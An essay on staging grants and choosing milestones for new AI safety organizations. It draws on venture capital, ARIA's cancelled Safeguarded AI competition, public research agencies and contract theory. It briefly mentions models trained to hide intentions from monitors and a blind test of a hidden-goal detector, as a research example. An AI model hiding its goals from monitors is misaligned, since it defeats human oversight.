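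New funds soon put the idea into practice under the name "venture philanthropy". *"Build Capital." Inside the World of Venture Philanthropy* lists several, including Social Venture Partners, founded in the Pacific Northwest in 1997, and the Draper Richards Foundation, which two venture capitalists started in 2001. Social Venture Partners offered charities its members' time as well as money and aimed for long relationships. The language of investing spread much further. William Foster's *Money to Grow On* reports that 77 of the 100 largest American foundations described some of their work on their websites as a kind of investing.

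The movement's main complaint was that grants were too short. Only 5.2% of the more than 35,000 grants that foundations made in 1995 in the five states with the most foundations lasted longer than a year, according to the 1997 article. The movement's supporters also wanted larger grants that paid for staff, training and accounting systems, because charities with good leaders were struggling to survive. A grantmaker that cites venture capital as a reason to split a one-year grant into two six-month pieces is doing almost the opposite of what they asked for.

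It is hard to say whether venture philanthropy worked. *The Construction and Evolution of Venture Philanthropy* found very little scholarly research on it, and most of the detailed writing came from people defending it, debating it or explaining how to do it.

### What an investor has and a grantmaker lacks

The best-known objections to comparing philanthropy with venture capital came early, and some have held up better than others. Mark Kramer, a venture investor and foundation trustee, argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venture Capital and Philanthropy* (1999) that the comparison was seriously misleading.

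Because a grantmaker doesn't receive shares, it can't respond to doubts by lowering the price it pays for them. An investor who is disappointed in a company but hasn't given up on it can offer to invest at a lower valuation, as happened in 7.7% of the deals in Cooley's latest report. The investor gets a larger share of the company in return for the extra risk, and the company survives. A grantmaker in the same position can only offer less money or attach more conditions. A five-person research group that receives half its budget may lose the people who made it worth funding. Doubts that would lower a startup's valuation can therefore end a nonprofit, which makes false stops more likely.

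Venture capitalists also differ from grantmakers in how much control they have. Kramer wrote that venture capitalists usually control their companies and often replace the managers when things go wrong, whereas a foundation can hardly force out a charity's founder. The contracts Kaplan and Strömberg studied gave investors less control than Kramer described. Investors held a majority of board seats in only 25% of rounds, and in 12% of first rounds. But they often gained power if the company did badly. They held a majority of the votes in 41% of first rounds if the founders met all their targets, and in 61% if the founders met none.

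When a company misses a milestone, its investor can sometimes change the management and carry on. A grantmaker can influence a grantee mainly through the next payment. Investors with voting and board majorities were also more likely to make committed money conditional on milestones, so they used tranches in addition to control. A grantmaker that borrows only the tranches leaves out that control. It could ask for a board seat, but one seat out of five would give it better information without the power to replace anyone.

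The objection about measurement is weaker at the seed stage. Kramer pointed out that profits, revenue and market share are easy to count and social benefits are not. That is true of an established company, but in nearly 40% of the rounds that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, the company had no revenue yet. Investors had to price its shares largely on their opinion of its future, much as a grantmaker has to judge a new research group. They eventually find out whether they were right, when the company goes public, gets sold or collapses. A grantmaker may never find out whether a piece of safety research prevented any harm, so it has less chance to learn which of its reviews were wrong.

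Rival investors can correct a mistaken refusal. If one investor declines to join the next round, another can take its place, and if the company then thrives, the first investor knows that declining lost it money. This protection is imperfect because an outsider may reasonably wonder why an existing investor has dropped out. Some contracts discourage this by penalizing investors who skip a later round. These "pay-to-play" terms appeared in 11.1% of Cooley's deals in the third quarter of 2026, the highest share since its reports began in 2014. Lerner and Nanda also worry that a fairly small number of investors control much of the money for radical new technology, and that only a narrow band of technologies suits those investors.

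AI safety funding is much more concentrated still. If Coefficient Giving declined to renew a $2 million grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to spend almost 6% of its annual budget to replace it. Other funders may also assume that Coefficient Giving knew something they didn't. If the organization then closes, nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the analogy with venture capital, and it is worse for the largest funder than for a small one whose grantees can turn to other funders.

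A successful startup can raise large sums elsewhere and soon outgrow its first backers, but a charity, as Kramer observed, usually needs its early supporters for many years. A funder that stages all its grants will therefore face more renewal decisions with every organization it helps to start. Investors are also more used to failure than most foundation boards are.

### The case for borrowing anyway

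The basic reason for staging still holds despite these differences, because the earlier calculation of a review's value didn't involve shares or a board. A grantmaker's job is easier than an investor's in one respect, since it doesn't have to argue with the founders over who gets the proceeds. It can also choose the conditions that investors find easiest to check, such as whether a key person has joined.

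There is some evidence that an investor's close attention improves a company's performance. Lerner and Nanda describe a study by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), which found that companies performed better after a new airline route made it easier for their existing investors to visit. Airlines presumably didn't choose their routes to suit particular startups, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of closely and loosely supervised companies. But it is evidence for visiting rather than for withholding money, and a grantmaker can visit an organization it has paid in full.

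Perhaps the most attractive thing to borrow is investors' practice of putting more money into companies that are doing well. Foster argues that donors lack investors' techniques for spotting and growing the most promising organizations, so the best nonprofits often stay far below their potential. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's pre-seed, seed and scale grants already come close to what Foster wants. A funder can also add money this way after paying the first grant in full, if it follows the work closely enough to notice when it is going well.

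## What phased research programmes show

Public research agencies also pay in stages, and they resemble grantmakers more closely than venture capitalists do because they usually don't take shares in what they fund. In 2025, Britain's ARIA tried to found an AI safety organization through a two-phase competition, but it cancelled the second phase without making an award.

### ARIA's £18 million competition

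Safeguarded AI is a £59 million ARIA programme that set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. In the original design, a "gatekeeper" would check an AI agent's proposed actions against a formal model of, for example, a power grid, and against a precise statement of what counted as safe. Technical Area 1 would build the software tools, Technical Area 2 the machine learning and Technical Area 3 the applications.

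In August 2024, ARIA was looking for a single non-profit to carry out all of Technical Area 2. Founders could start it from scratch, or an existing company or institution could set it up. ARIA also wanted unusually strong governance and security because the technology could be misused. Its *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) left most details of the organization to a preliminary phase.

| Date | Event |
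|---|---|
| August 2024 | ARIA seeks expressions of interest |
| 2 April 2025 | Phase 1 opens, with £1 million for up to five teams |
| 25 June 2025 | Phase 2 opens, with £18 million for one organization |
| 1 October 2025 | Deadline for Phase 2 applications; ARIA stops the selection close to this date |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA publishes an interview explaining why |
| Early 2026 | Planned start of the £18 million grant |

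ARIA's Phase 1 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered each team enough to fund one or two full-time people for 3.5 months. ARIA paid the teams to write a full Phase 2 application, not to do research, and hoped this would produce more good proposals and make the large Phase 2 award less risky. The teams could meet at least twice with programme director David Dalrymple and scientific director Yoshua Bengio. They could also charge some of the legal and accounting costs of setting up an organization, which ARIA often doesn't cover.

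The Phase 2 call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked applicants for 30 to 50 pages, of which up to 40 could deal with the organization rather than the research. Applicants had to choose a legal form, design a board and explain how they would recruit a chief executive if they didn't have one. Ideally they would attach letters from people who had agreed to join if the bid succeeded. They also needed at least £3.6 million from other funders, which could be conditional on winning ARIA's grant. Much of this is the ordinary work of founding an organization.

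In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple described how the competition ended. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had turned out more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. Many of the abilities the new organization was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed to stop.

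By then the teams had presumably finished most of their proposals. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists two three-month Safeguarded AI awards from July that were probably for Phase 1: £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre and £106,750 to Recursive Safeguarding. The Phase 2 deadline was less than 12 weeks after those award dates, so the teams would have needed to approach funders and future staff during the summer.

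ARIA has explained where the £18 million went but not what happened to the teams. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, wrote in the programme's revised plan that the money went to the software tools in Technical Area 1. In *Safeguarded AI*, she dates that plan to May 2026. ARIA's funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists the machine learning competition as "cancelled as part of a strategic pivot".

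### When the next stage disappears

Staging benefited ARIA by giving it time to change its mind. It had set aside no more than £1 million for Phase 1, and could still move £18 million to work it now considered more valuable. But Phase 1 seems to have had little to do with what ARIA decided. The evidence that changed its mind came from the progress of AI models elsewhere, which it could have followed without funding any teams.

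For the teams, the risk that ARIA would cancel was different from the risk of failing a review. ARIA had warned in the Phase 1 call that it might fund nobody, but only if it lacked "sufficient levels of confidence" in the applicants. A strong team could reasonably have thought that a better proposal would protect it. Suppose a team had a 60% chance of winning if ARIA made an award, and there was a 50% chance that ARIA would cancel. The team's overall chance was then 30%, and a better proposal could not have raised it above 50%.

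In the earlier calculation for the $1.2 million nonprofit, a 10% chance that the funder renews nobody removed almost all the gain from a good review. With a 50% chance, staging would lose $442,000 compared with paying in full. That figure assumes the nonprofit's work is still worth doing, whereas Dalrymple thought the planned machine learning work had lost much of its value. If he was right, spending £18 million on the original plan would have been a mistake, however good the teams were.

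It is harder to say whether not founding the organization was also a mistake. ARIA had told applicants to list many research directions and expect to drop most of them. It had also asked how their results would compare with the general progress of AI, and how they would use increasingly automated research. A team with good answers might have been able to change course with the £18 million as readily as ARIA did. But an organization that has just hired machine learning researchers has an obvious reason to keep doing machine learning, and ARIA would have found it harder to move the money to software tools. A funder that mainly wants a particular piece of research should probably keep the freedom to move its money. If it mainly wants a capable new institution, it should be slower to stop when only the first research plan is out of date.

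The requirement for outside money made the teams more vulnerable. Other funders could make their £3.6 million conditional on ARIA paying its £18 million, so a team that had met the minimum this way stood to lose £21.6 million when ARIA pulled out. These promises would have shown ARIA that others believed in the team, but they couldn't support the organization without ARIA's money. A smaller unconditional grant would have been more useful for that, though it's difficult to raise money for an organization that doesn't exist yet.

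The competition was also slow. About 17 months passed between ARIA's first request for interest and the planned start of a two-year grant. A quick first payment can save time, as with Coefficient Giving's initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, but ARIA's first payment funded only the writing of another application. The research could not start until the second phase, and by then the case for it had weakened.

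It was right to stop quickly once Dalrymple expected to choose nobody. ARIA had planned to give applicants its decision on 17 November, almost seven weeks after the deadline. Founders waiting for an answer would have had to turn down other work or put off looking for it, and their Phase 1 money would have run out. Some applicants may have had no Phase 1 money, since anyone could enter Phase 2 and teams that missed the Phase 1 deadline could meet the programme's directors but not get a grant.

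Teams in Technical Area 3 were preparing applications for industries such as energy and medicine. ARIA dropped the planned second phase there too and turned to cybersecurity, according to its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. It let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The programme as a whole still had £59 million behind it, so a team could not have predicted from the overall budget that its own next stage would be cancelled.

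### A go/no-go review inside a longer award

ARIA funded two other parts of the programme differently. Technical Area 1.2 was to build the database and proof-checking software behind the gatekeeper, and Technical Area 1.3 was to build the interfaces for using it. In February 2025, ARIA published a call for both, again titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), with £14.2 million for three to six teams. It would award funding for the full 27 or 30 months, with a go/no-go review after 12 months to decide whether funding would continue.

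This is closer to a grant with milestone tranches than to a competition. The teams don't have to beat each other or apply again, and they know at the start how much they can receive. Several of ARIA's awards from that summer have matching lengths, including £4.0 million over 27 months to Obsidian Systems and £3.0 million over 30 months to Hash. A company with an award of that size can plan for its second year, even though it still has to pass a review.

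The first-year tests are also modest. ARIA would judge the software teams on whether they had worked out what the software needed to do, and the interface teams on whether they had identified, designed and tested a small set of interfaces. It would not expect a finished product. The review could lead to a larger project, a change of direction or, if there was no viable way forward, an orderly end. ARIA is less likely to stop a project by mistake under this arrangement than if it could only pay or not pay, because it can ask a team with a bad plan for a better one.

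Under ARIA's call, decisions can depend on further agreed milestones where these are needed to fit the programme's "evolving priorities". A team that has done everything in its original plan could therefore still face a new test because ARIA's priorities have changed.

A funder's change of priorities can unintentionally affect other organizations, as one of the milestones shows. The teams in Technical Areas 1.2 and 1.3 were supposed to have their requirements approved by the new machine learning organization by May 2026, and that organization was also due to take over maintenance of their code in 2027. When ARIA cancelled it, nobody was left to do either. ARIA was willing to fix this and could do so easily, by approving the documents itself or choosing someone else, but the teams depended on that willingness. A grantee should be wary of a binding milestone that depends on another organization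 the same funder hasn't yet funded.

When Ammann took over, ARIA said that the contracts, funding and objectives in Technical Area 1 would stay the same. The longer awards may have protected these teams, but the pivot also favoured their work and brought it another £18 million. A better test would be a case where a funder lost interest in a team halfway through a long award.

### Two other safety schemes

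The first phase of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, run by the UK's AI Security Institute with two public research funders, pays for research itself. The scheme supports work on making society and its infrastructure safer as AI spreads. When the government opened the scheme in October 2024, it offered £4 million for about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 each, and kept the rest of the £8.5 million budget for later phases.

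Here a project that gets no second grant has still done some research with the first. But if many projects deserve a second grant, the remaining £4.5 million won't be enough to fund them all well. Dividing it equally among 20 projects would give each £225,000, hardly more than the first grant. If five projects shared it, each would get £900,000 and the other 15 would get nothing, even if most of them had done well. Founders need to know roughly how many second grants there will be, because they can't learn much about their chances from a promise to consider everyone for more funding.

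These grants also went to projects rather than mainly to new organizations. A university can often find other work for a researcher whose project ends, but a five-person nonprofit with one funder can't. If a seed programme renewed grants at a rate that seems reasonable for the second phase of a research scheme, most of its organizations could close.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives individuals budgets for speculation grants, which they can pay to applicants before the full review has reached a decision. If the review later recommends more, the early payment counts towards the total. In 2025 some speculation grants were larger than the amount the full review recommended.

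If an organization receives $100,000 early and the full review then recommends only $60,000, the fund has paid $40,000 more than its reviewers recommended. That may still be a good deal if the organization could start two months sooner, since two months were worth $120,000 on average to the funder of the $1.2 million nonprofit. The comparison is less favourable if the reviewers would have recommended nothing, or if the person making the early grant is easily impressed.

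Unlike ARIA's first phase, a speculation grant also protects the applicant if the full review is late or the fund changes its priorities, because the organization already has money for its actual work. For a small funder, such grants may be the simplest way to combine a quick start with a careful later decision.

### What a small first award can do by itself

The best evidence on whether small first awards work comes from *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), which studied the US Department of Energy's grants to small energy companies. Companies could win about $150,000 in Phase 1 to test an idea, and the winners could then apply for about $1 million in Phase 2.

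Howell used the department's rankings to compare companies that just won an award with companies that just missed one, because winners as a whole were probably better companies than losers to begin with. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing exactly how many the budget would cover, so companies just above and just below the cutoff should have been much alike. Any later difference between them was probably due to the grant.

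A Phase 1 award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. It also greatly increased patenting and revenue, and the benefits were greater for companies that had more trouble raising money. The money seems to have helped because companies used it to build and test prototypes, so investors could see whether the technology worked. Howell concluded that investors being impressed by the government's choice of company was probably not the main reason.

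Phase 2 awards had much less effect than Phase 1 awards, even though they were more than six times as large. Howell found that they had no effect on venture capital and only a modest one on patents. One reason is that many successful Phase 1 companies had found private investors and didn't apply, so the second competition attracted a weaker group.

A small grant can be worth making even if no second grant follows. The earlier calculation assumed that a stopped organization produces nothing, which was clearly wrong for these companies. The department could also divide the $1 million it spends on one larger award into six or seven Phase 1 awards. If each raised its recipient's chance of getting venture capital by nine percentage points, together they would produce about 0.6 extra venture-backed companies on average. The true number might be lower, because the department would have to fund lower-ranked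 applicants.

A funder should also notice which grantees apply for renewal. If the strongest have found other money, the applicants will look worse than the original group, and the funder may wrongly decide that its first grants failed. It should count organizations that left because they were doing well as successes.

After a first grant, an energy company with a working prototype can approach many investors who hope to make a profit, but a nonprofit with a promising way to detect deceptive AI has only a few possible funders, and they may disagree about whether its first results mean anything. Howell's findings therefore apply best to a safety organization that builds something others will buy, such as tamper-resistant hardware. For a research group, the findings support trying small grants but give little reason to assume that somebody else will pay for the next stage.

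### Changing a project before ending it

The Department of Energy also houses ARPA-E, an agency that funds risky energy technology and manages its projects much more closely. Its program directors agree on technical milestones with each team and review progress regularly. If a project runs into trouble, they can change its goals, extend it, alter its budget or end it early.

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal records to study these decisions in *Know When to Fold 'Em*. They found that ending a project is one of several choices, and that directors also manage risk by revising projects after they start. The study describes ARPA-E's practice but doesn't compare it with another method. We can't observe what the ended projects would have achieved with another year's funding, so we can't tell from the records how many of them ARPA-E was wrong to end.

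Still, the wider choice is useful if the person making it has good judgement. In the $1.2 million example, 10% of good organizations fail the good review. If a change of plan saved half of them, the gain from staging would rise from $116,000 to $184,000. But weak organizations will also ask for another chance. If a quarter of the weak organizations that fail the review got one and still produced nothing, the gain would fall back to $121,000. If half did, it would drop to $58,000, and the funder would have done better to stick to its original decision.

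This is a serious difficulty for AI safety funders. An ARPA-E director can often ask whether a battery stores more energy than it did last quarter and hire outside engineers to check. A safety grantmaker may have to decide whether a failed experiment shows that the idea was bad or has uncovered a more important problem. That takes time and technical knowledge, and a grantmaker who oversees dozens of organizations may not have enough of either.

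ARPA-E often funds one project inside a university or company that has other income, so when it ends the project, the organization usually survives and its staff can use what they learned in other work. Ending a seed grant may close the whole organization. A safety funder should therefore need stronger evidence before it stops funding, and should be more willing to pay for a change of plan.

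## Choosing milestones for research that is hard to verify early

The US Department of Energy's *Statement of Project Objectives* (2026), a template for its grantees, includes a sample go/no-go criterion for a company developing a coating for glass panels. The company sends five coated slides to a national laboratory, and at least three must pass, so a failure leaves little to argue about. By month 12, the company must show that a 100-litre batch improves performance by more than two percentage points.

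A new AI safety group usually has nothing a laboratory could test, and its most important claims may be about AI systems that nobody has built yet. The founders and the funder still have to agree on what would count as progress in the first year, but the events that are easiest to check are mostly poor evidence of good research.

### Four tests

Payment should depend on a milestone only if the funder and the organization can both observe it, it is within the organization's control, good organizations are much more likely to reach it than weak ones, and it is hard to fake.

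To make milestones observable, the Department of Energy asks grantees to state what will be checked, how, where and by whom. A milestone like "significant progress on detecting deception" can't meet that standard, because two honest people could read the same results and disagree about whether the grantee had reached it.

A group's control over its milestones matters because outsiders can keep a good group from meeting them. A charity regulator may be slow, a conference may reject a sound paper, and an AI company may lose interest in a tool. ARIA's software teams had a milestone that required approval from an organization ARIA then decided not to found.

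How much more often must weak organizations miss a milestone? In the earlier notation, good organizations miss it with probability 1 − s and weak ones with probability 1 − f. Before counting the cost of the review, a funder gains by stopping those that miss it only if

(1 − f)/(1 − s) > p(V − T)/((1 − p)T)

For the $1.2 million nonprofit, the right-hand side is about 3.8. If 10% of good organizations miss the milestone, at least 38% of weak ones must miss it. If 20% of good ones miss it, at least 76% of weak ones must. Few milestones in AI safety are likely to separate good organizations from weak ones that well.

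The date a group reaches a milestone can also be informative. Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, models a project with two stages in which a bad idea can pass the first stage, though more slowly than a good one, but can never pass the second. Many safety ideas may similarly work on a small model but fail on a large one. Wolf's best contract gives researchers who pass the first stage early more time for the second. A funder who only checks at month 7 whether a group has reached a milestone can't distinguish a group that got there in month 3 from one that got there the day before.

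A milestone is more tempting to fake when faking it costs little relative to the payment it releases. If $20,000 of work can produce something that looks like a result, a weak group will be tempted to spend that money to release $300,000. Misleading reports are common even in ordinary software projects. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports.

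The table gives rough ratings for milestones that a seed grant might use in its first year.

| Milestone | Both sides can observe it | Within the group's control | Separates good from weak | Costly to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal set-up and spending | Yes | Mostly | Hardly | Yes |
| Hires | Yes | Partly | A little | Yes |
| Working tool or dataset | Yes, if an outsider tries it | Mostly | Depends on the trial | Depends on the trial |
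| Publication | Yes | Partly | Less than it used to | Less than it used to |
| Outside use | Mostly | No | Fairly well | Mostly |
| Decisive experiment | Yes, if agreed in advance | Running it, but not the result | Tests the idea more than the group | Yes, if an outsider holds the answers |
| Expert judgement of unpublished work | The verdict, but not always the reasons | Mostly | Potentially very well | Yes |

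Frequent milestones tend to measure activity. AISI's Alignment Project makes monthly payments subject to "milestone-based reporting", but hardly any group will have a new finding every month. The Department of Energy requires at least one milestone a quarter, but only one a year has to demonstrate a technical achievement rather than the completion of a task.

### Set-up, spending and hires

Almost any serious group can register a charity and open a bank account, so a funder learns almost nothing about a group's research from these steps. A funder can still reasonably require them before sending a large payment, because they protect the money. The agreement should allow for delays by the regulator, perhaps by letting an established charity hold the grant in the meantime.

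Spending is a worse milestone. Suppose a group can't receive its second payment until it has spent 80% of the first. If it finds a way to run its experiments at half the cost, it has to wait for its money or waste some. A spending report is still useful, and Foresight Institute asks for one in its regular progress updates. A group that has spent very little by month 6 may be thrifty or may be stuck, and a short conversation should be enough to find out which.

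Some venture investors tie payments to hires, but in a research group a hiring deadline can lead the founders to hire the wrong person. Suppose $300,000 depends on two research hires by month 6, and the best candidate can't start until month 8. The founders can wait and perhaps lose the money, or hire someone weaker who is free now. Most would hire the weaker candidate, who would then be a quarter of a four-person group and need supervision from the people best able to do the research.

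A funder can avoid this by tying the money to each hire and dropping the deadline. It might commit $150,000 for each of two researchers and pay it whenever they join during the first year. The founders then lose no money by waiting two months, and the funder doesn't pay salaries for empty posts. The founders still have some incentive to hire just anyone, but much less, because each payment covers only that person's cost. This arrangement suits a funder whose main doubt is how quickly the group can grow.

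A funder who is unsure whether the founders can attract good people needs to ask who joined, who turned the job down and why. The answers are more informative than the number of hires but harder for both sides to agree on, so they are better as a topic for discussion than as a condition for payment.

### Tools and outside use

"Release a software library for studying AI models" is a weak milestone because a group can meet it by uploading code that nobody can run. A much better milestone requires a researcher outside the group to install the library and use it to reproduce a stated result on a model the group hasn't prepared, which takes perhaps a day. Datasets need a similar check because thousands of examples are easy to generate, and a reader may have to inspect a hundred at random to find out whether they measure anything.

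Outside use is better evidence because other researchers have their own reasons not to waste time on a bad tool. But it usually comes late. The Department of Energy's sample plan for the coating company requires a letter of intent from a prospective customer by month 16, letters from two more by month 30, and a machine sold and installed by month 36. A seed grant may end before a safety group reaches the equivalent of the month-30 milestone.

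A group also can't control whether anyone adopts its work. An AI company might have no staff free to try a new monitoring tool, or might use it without telling anyone. Evidence of adoption can be misleading too, because a well-connected group can ask a friend to write a kind letter, and anyone can inflate a download count. A funder can learn a lot by asking one outside team what it did with the tool and what went wrong, but it would be harsh to withhold money because nobody had used the tool by month 12.

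### Papers

A publication milestone requires approval from reviewers the funder didn't choose, but review is slow and partly a matter of luck. If a good group can submit its paper to two conferences before month 12 and has a 50% chance of acceptance at each, it has a 25% chance of missing the milestone through bad luck alone. Requiring only submission removes the luck, but then a group can meet the milestone without any reviewer approving its work.

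AI agents have made papers less useful as a milestone. They can write the code, run routine experiments and draft the text, so a group with no good ideas can quickly produce a respectable manuscript. Suppose that 90% of good groups and 40% of weak ones used to publish something acceptable in their first year. With the figures for the $1.2 million nonprofit, ending funding for groups that didn't would have gained $80,000 before review costs. If 95% of good groups and 80% of weak ones now publish something acceptable, the gain is only $4,000. These percentages are invented, but papers almost certainly distinguish good groups from weak ones less well than they did. Grantmakers who learned to judge groups by their papers a few years ago may be relying on a signal that is now much weaker.

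Some safety findings should stay private. A group that discovers an easy way to remove a model's safeguards, or to train a model to hide its intentions from monitors, may do harm by publishing it. A milestone that requires publication would penalize the group for being careful. The funder can count a confidential report equally, provided that a qualified outsider reads it. The outside reader is needed because a group with no results could otherwise claim that its findings were too dangerous to share.

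A few public funders want to move away from papers altogether. America's National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent research organizations that will receive milestone-based funding. The NSF wants them to go beyond publications and datasets and turn early prototypes into platforms that private investors will pay to expand. That goal is fairly clear for an X-Lab building quantum components, but most safety research will never attract a private investor. A safety funder that stops counting papers therefore needs another way to judge the research.

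### Asking an expert

An expert who reads a group's unpublished work and questions the researchers for an hour can learn things that all other milestones miss. The expert can ask why the group dropped an experiment, or what result would change its mind. It is much harder to fake a good answer to an unexpected question than to produce fluent text. The group also doesn't have to wait for a conference or publish anything hazardous.

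Experts make mistakes, though, and in a young field they often disagree about which approaches are promising. Suppose an expert approves 80% of good groups and rejects 70% of weak ones. With the usual figures, a funder that follows the expert's verdict loses $20,000 on average compared with paying in full. If two such experts judge each group separately, and their errors are independent, a funder that stops paying only when both reject a group will drop 4% of good groups and 49% of weak ones. It then gains $122,000 on average compared with paying in full.

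Experts who trained together or belong to the same school of thought will make some of the same errors, so adding a second expert probably helps less than it would if their errors were independent. It may not help at all with the most unusual groups, which both experts might reject for the same reason. Choosing two people with different views of the field helps more than choosing the two most eminent.

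### What only the researchers know

Researchers usually know how their work is going before the funder does, so it seems sensible to ask them and base payments on what they report. Economists have studied when this is a good idea.

*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) models a funder who hires a researcher for a project that may or may not be promising. In each period, the researcher secretly chooses whether to work. Work can produce a success, which everyone can verify and which ends the project. It can also produce a private finding, such as a test result that only the researcher can interpret. The finding is worth nothing by itself, but it proves the project is promising.

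Li's main example is easier to follow if each period of work costs the researcher $10,000. The project has a 75% chance of being promising. If it is, each period has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of a finding. If it isn't, each period has a 10% chance of success and no chance of a finding.

Suppose first that the funder can see findings too. After a finding, both sides know that the next period has a 50% chance of success, so a $20,000 bonus for success is enough to cover the researcher's $10,000. Without a finding, the researcher grows more pessimistic. After two periods without one, the project has a 43% chance of being promising and the third period has a 27% chance of success, so the bonus has to be about $36,800. The funder has to offer that much in the first two periods as well, or the researcher could idle, stay optimistic and wait for the better bonus. Under the best contract,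 the bonus is therefore $36,800 for the first three periods and falls to $20,000 as soon as there is a finding.

This contract fails if only the researcher can see the finding, because reporting good news lowers the researcher's pay, so the researcher hides it. A researcher who reports a finding after the first period has their bonus cut to $20,000. One who keeps quiet can work the second period, at a cost of $10,000, for a 50% chance of $36,800, which has an expected value of $18,400.

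To get an honest report, the funder has to make reporting at least as rewarding as hiding. Li proves that the cheapest way to do this is not to tie pay to reports. Instead, the funder announces one schedule of bonuses at the start. In the example, the bonuses are $35,700, $36,100 and $36,800 for success in the first three periods, and $20,000 after that. The earliest bonuses can be slightly lower because a researcher who gets a finding early has more well-paid periods left in which to benefit from it. From the fourth period, only a researcher with a finding will think the $20,000 bonus is worth working for, so the researcher's decision whether to continue gives the funder the same information as an honest report.

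The same contract is best even if researchers can prove their findings and so can't fake them, because they can still hide them. Li compares this contract with those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which generally sets each year's amount when it makes an award. The NIH reads annual progress reports to decide whether to continue funding, and doesn't adjust the amount based on the findings.

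### A contract that asks for progress

Reports play a larger part in Green and Taylor's model, in which a project needs two breakthroughs and everyone knows from the start that it can succeed. Only the researcher sees the first breakthrough, while everyone sees the second. The researcher can also secretly divert the funding.

A single deadline works badly when a project needs two breakthroughs and the funder can't verify the first. As the deadline approaches, a researcher who still needs both has little hope of finishing and stops trying. The funder would like to stop funding anyone who hasn't had the first breakthrough by some earlier date, but then researchers who hadn't had it would claim they had.

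Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. The funder guarantees the money up to that date, then asks whether the researcher has made the first breakthrough. A researcher who reports one gets a fairly short, fixed time to finish. Otherwise the researcher goes on probation, and the funder may end the project at random at any moment until the researcher reports a breakthrough.

Suppose a project costs $50,000 a month and is worth $4 million if it succeeds. Each breakthrough takes six months of honest work on average, and a dishonest researcher could pocket the whole budget. Green and Taylor's formulas give a soft deadline of about 15 months. A researcher who reports the first breakthrough at that point gets another 7.6 months to finish. Otherwise, the project has about a 12% chance of being closed each month, and a researcher who makes the first breakthrough before it closes also gets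 7.6 months.

These terms give both kinds of researcher a reason to report truthfully. One who has had the first breakthrough prefers a guaranteed 7.6 months of funding to the risk of closure. One who hasn't could get 7.6 months of money by lying but would probably not finish, and the funder sets the risk of closure so that telling the truth is just as good. The funder does slightly better if reporting progress takes a little effort, but not if it takes too much, which is a reason to ask for a short written report rather than a phone call.

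The two models reach different conclusions about reports partly because they make different assumptions about idleness. In Li's model, the researcher gains nothing by staying on without working, so the funder can end a project just by offering too small a bonus. In Green and Taylor's model, the researcher can live on the budget without working, so the funder needs the threat of closure. Safety research is closer to Green and Taylor's model in that researchers draw a salary whether or not the work is going well, but closer to Li's in that nobody knows at the start whether a new group's idea is any good.

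Both models assume that the funder can commit to the whole contract in advance. More importantly, both assume that everyone can recognize final success and that the funder can pay a bonus for it. Alignment research may never produce a success that everyone can recognize. A method for detecting deception could pass every test on today's models and fail on a more capable one that deceives in a new way. Even if the method helped prevent a disaster, it might be impossible to tell that the disaster would otherwise have happened. Li also considers a success that only the researcher sees, but assumes that the researcher can prove it when they choose to, which doesn't help when the researcher can't tell whether the work succeeded either.

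Without a final bonus, most of the money researchers can hope for comes from the next payment or grant, which usually goes to groups with good news, so they are more likely to exaggerate a finding than to hide it. They could still gain from hiding one, for instance if a funder tells every group with a promising result to look for funding elsewhere. Scientists do hold results back. In a 1997 survey that Li cites, 19.8% of life-science faculty had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years.

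A grantmaker can't copy either contract but can use some of the reasoning behind them. It should set the size of the promised payments in advance and use reports to decide whether and how the work continues. It should also wait a good while before asking a new group for a breakthrough.

### Experiments that could end a line of research

Many groups never find out that their idea doesn't work, because they can always blame a disappointing result on the model's size or the choice of data. In a decisive experiment, the group says in advance which result would make it give up the approach.

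Suppose a group is building a detector that reads a model's internal activity to tell whether the model has a hidden goal. An outsider prepares ten models, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to train in a hidden goal, and keeps the answers secret. The group then submits its predictions. A detector no better than chance would get eight or more right only 5.5% of the time, while a 90% accurate detector would do so 93% of the time.

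A detector that is right 70% of the time might be a very promising start, but ten models are too few to judge it, because it would get eight or more right only 38% of the time. The group and the funder could therefore agree that eight or more is a success, five or fewer ends the approach, and six or seven leads to a test on a second set of ten. The 70% detector would then have a 15% chance of being dropped after the first set, compared with 62% for a worthless detector that is right half the time.

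A bad score is evidence that the detector doesn't work, but the group may still be good, since good researchers often have ideas that fail. A group that designs a hard test and reports a bad score is probably better than average. The payment should therefore depend on whether the group ran the experiment as agreed and reported the result, while the score should affect what the group does next.

A four-person group receiving $40,000 a month gives up $200,000 if it admits in month 7 that its idea has failed and loses its grant, rather than saying nothing until month 12. Li shows that paying outright for bad news can be best if researchers can prove the news, if continuing after it would be wasteful, and if a period with no news makes the project look less promising.

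With the same chances of success as before, suppose that work on an unpromising project has a 20% chance per period of proving that it is unpromising. The funder should then pay $20,000 for success and about $44,000 for proof of failure. The payment for failure is larger because it has to cover most of the cost of working on an unpromising project. Such a project has a 10% chance per period of earning the success bonus, which is worth $2,000, and an 18% chance of earning the payment for failure, which is worth the other $8,000. (The chance is 18% rather than 20% because a success in the same period ends the project first.)

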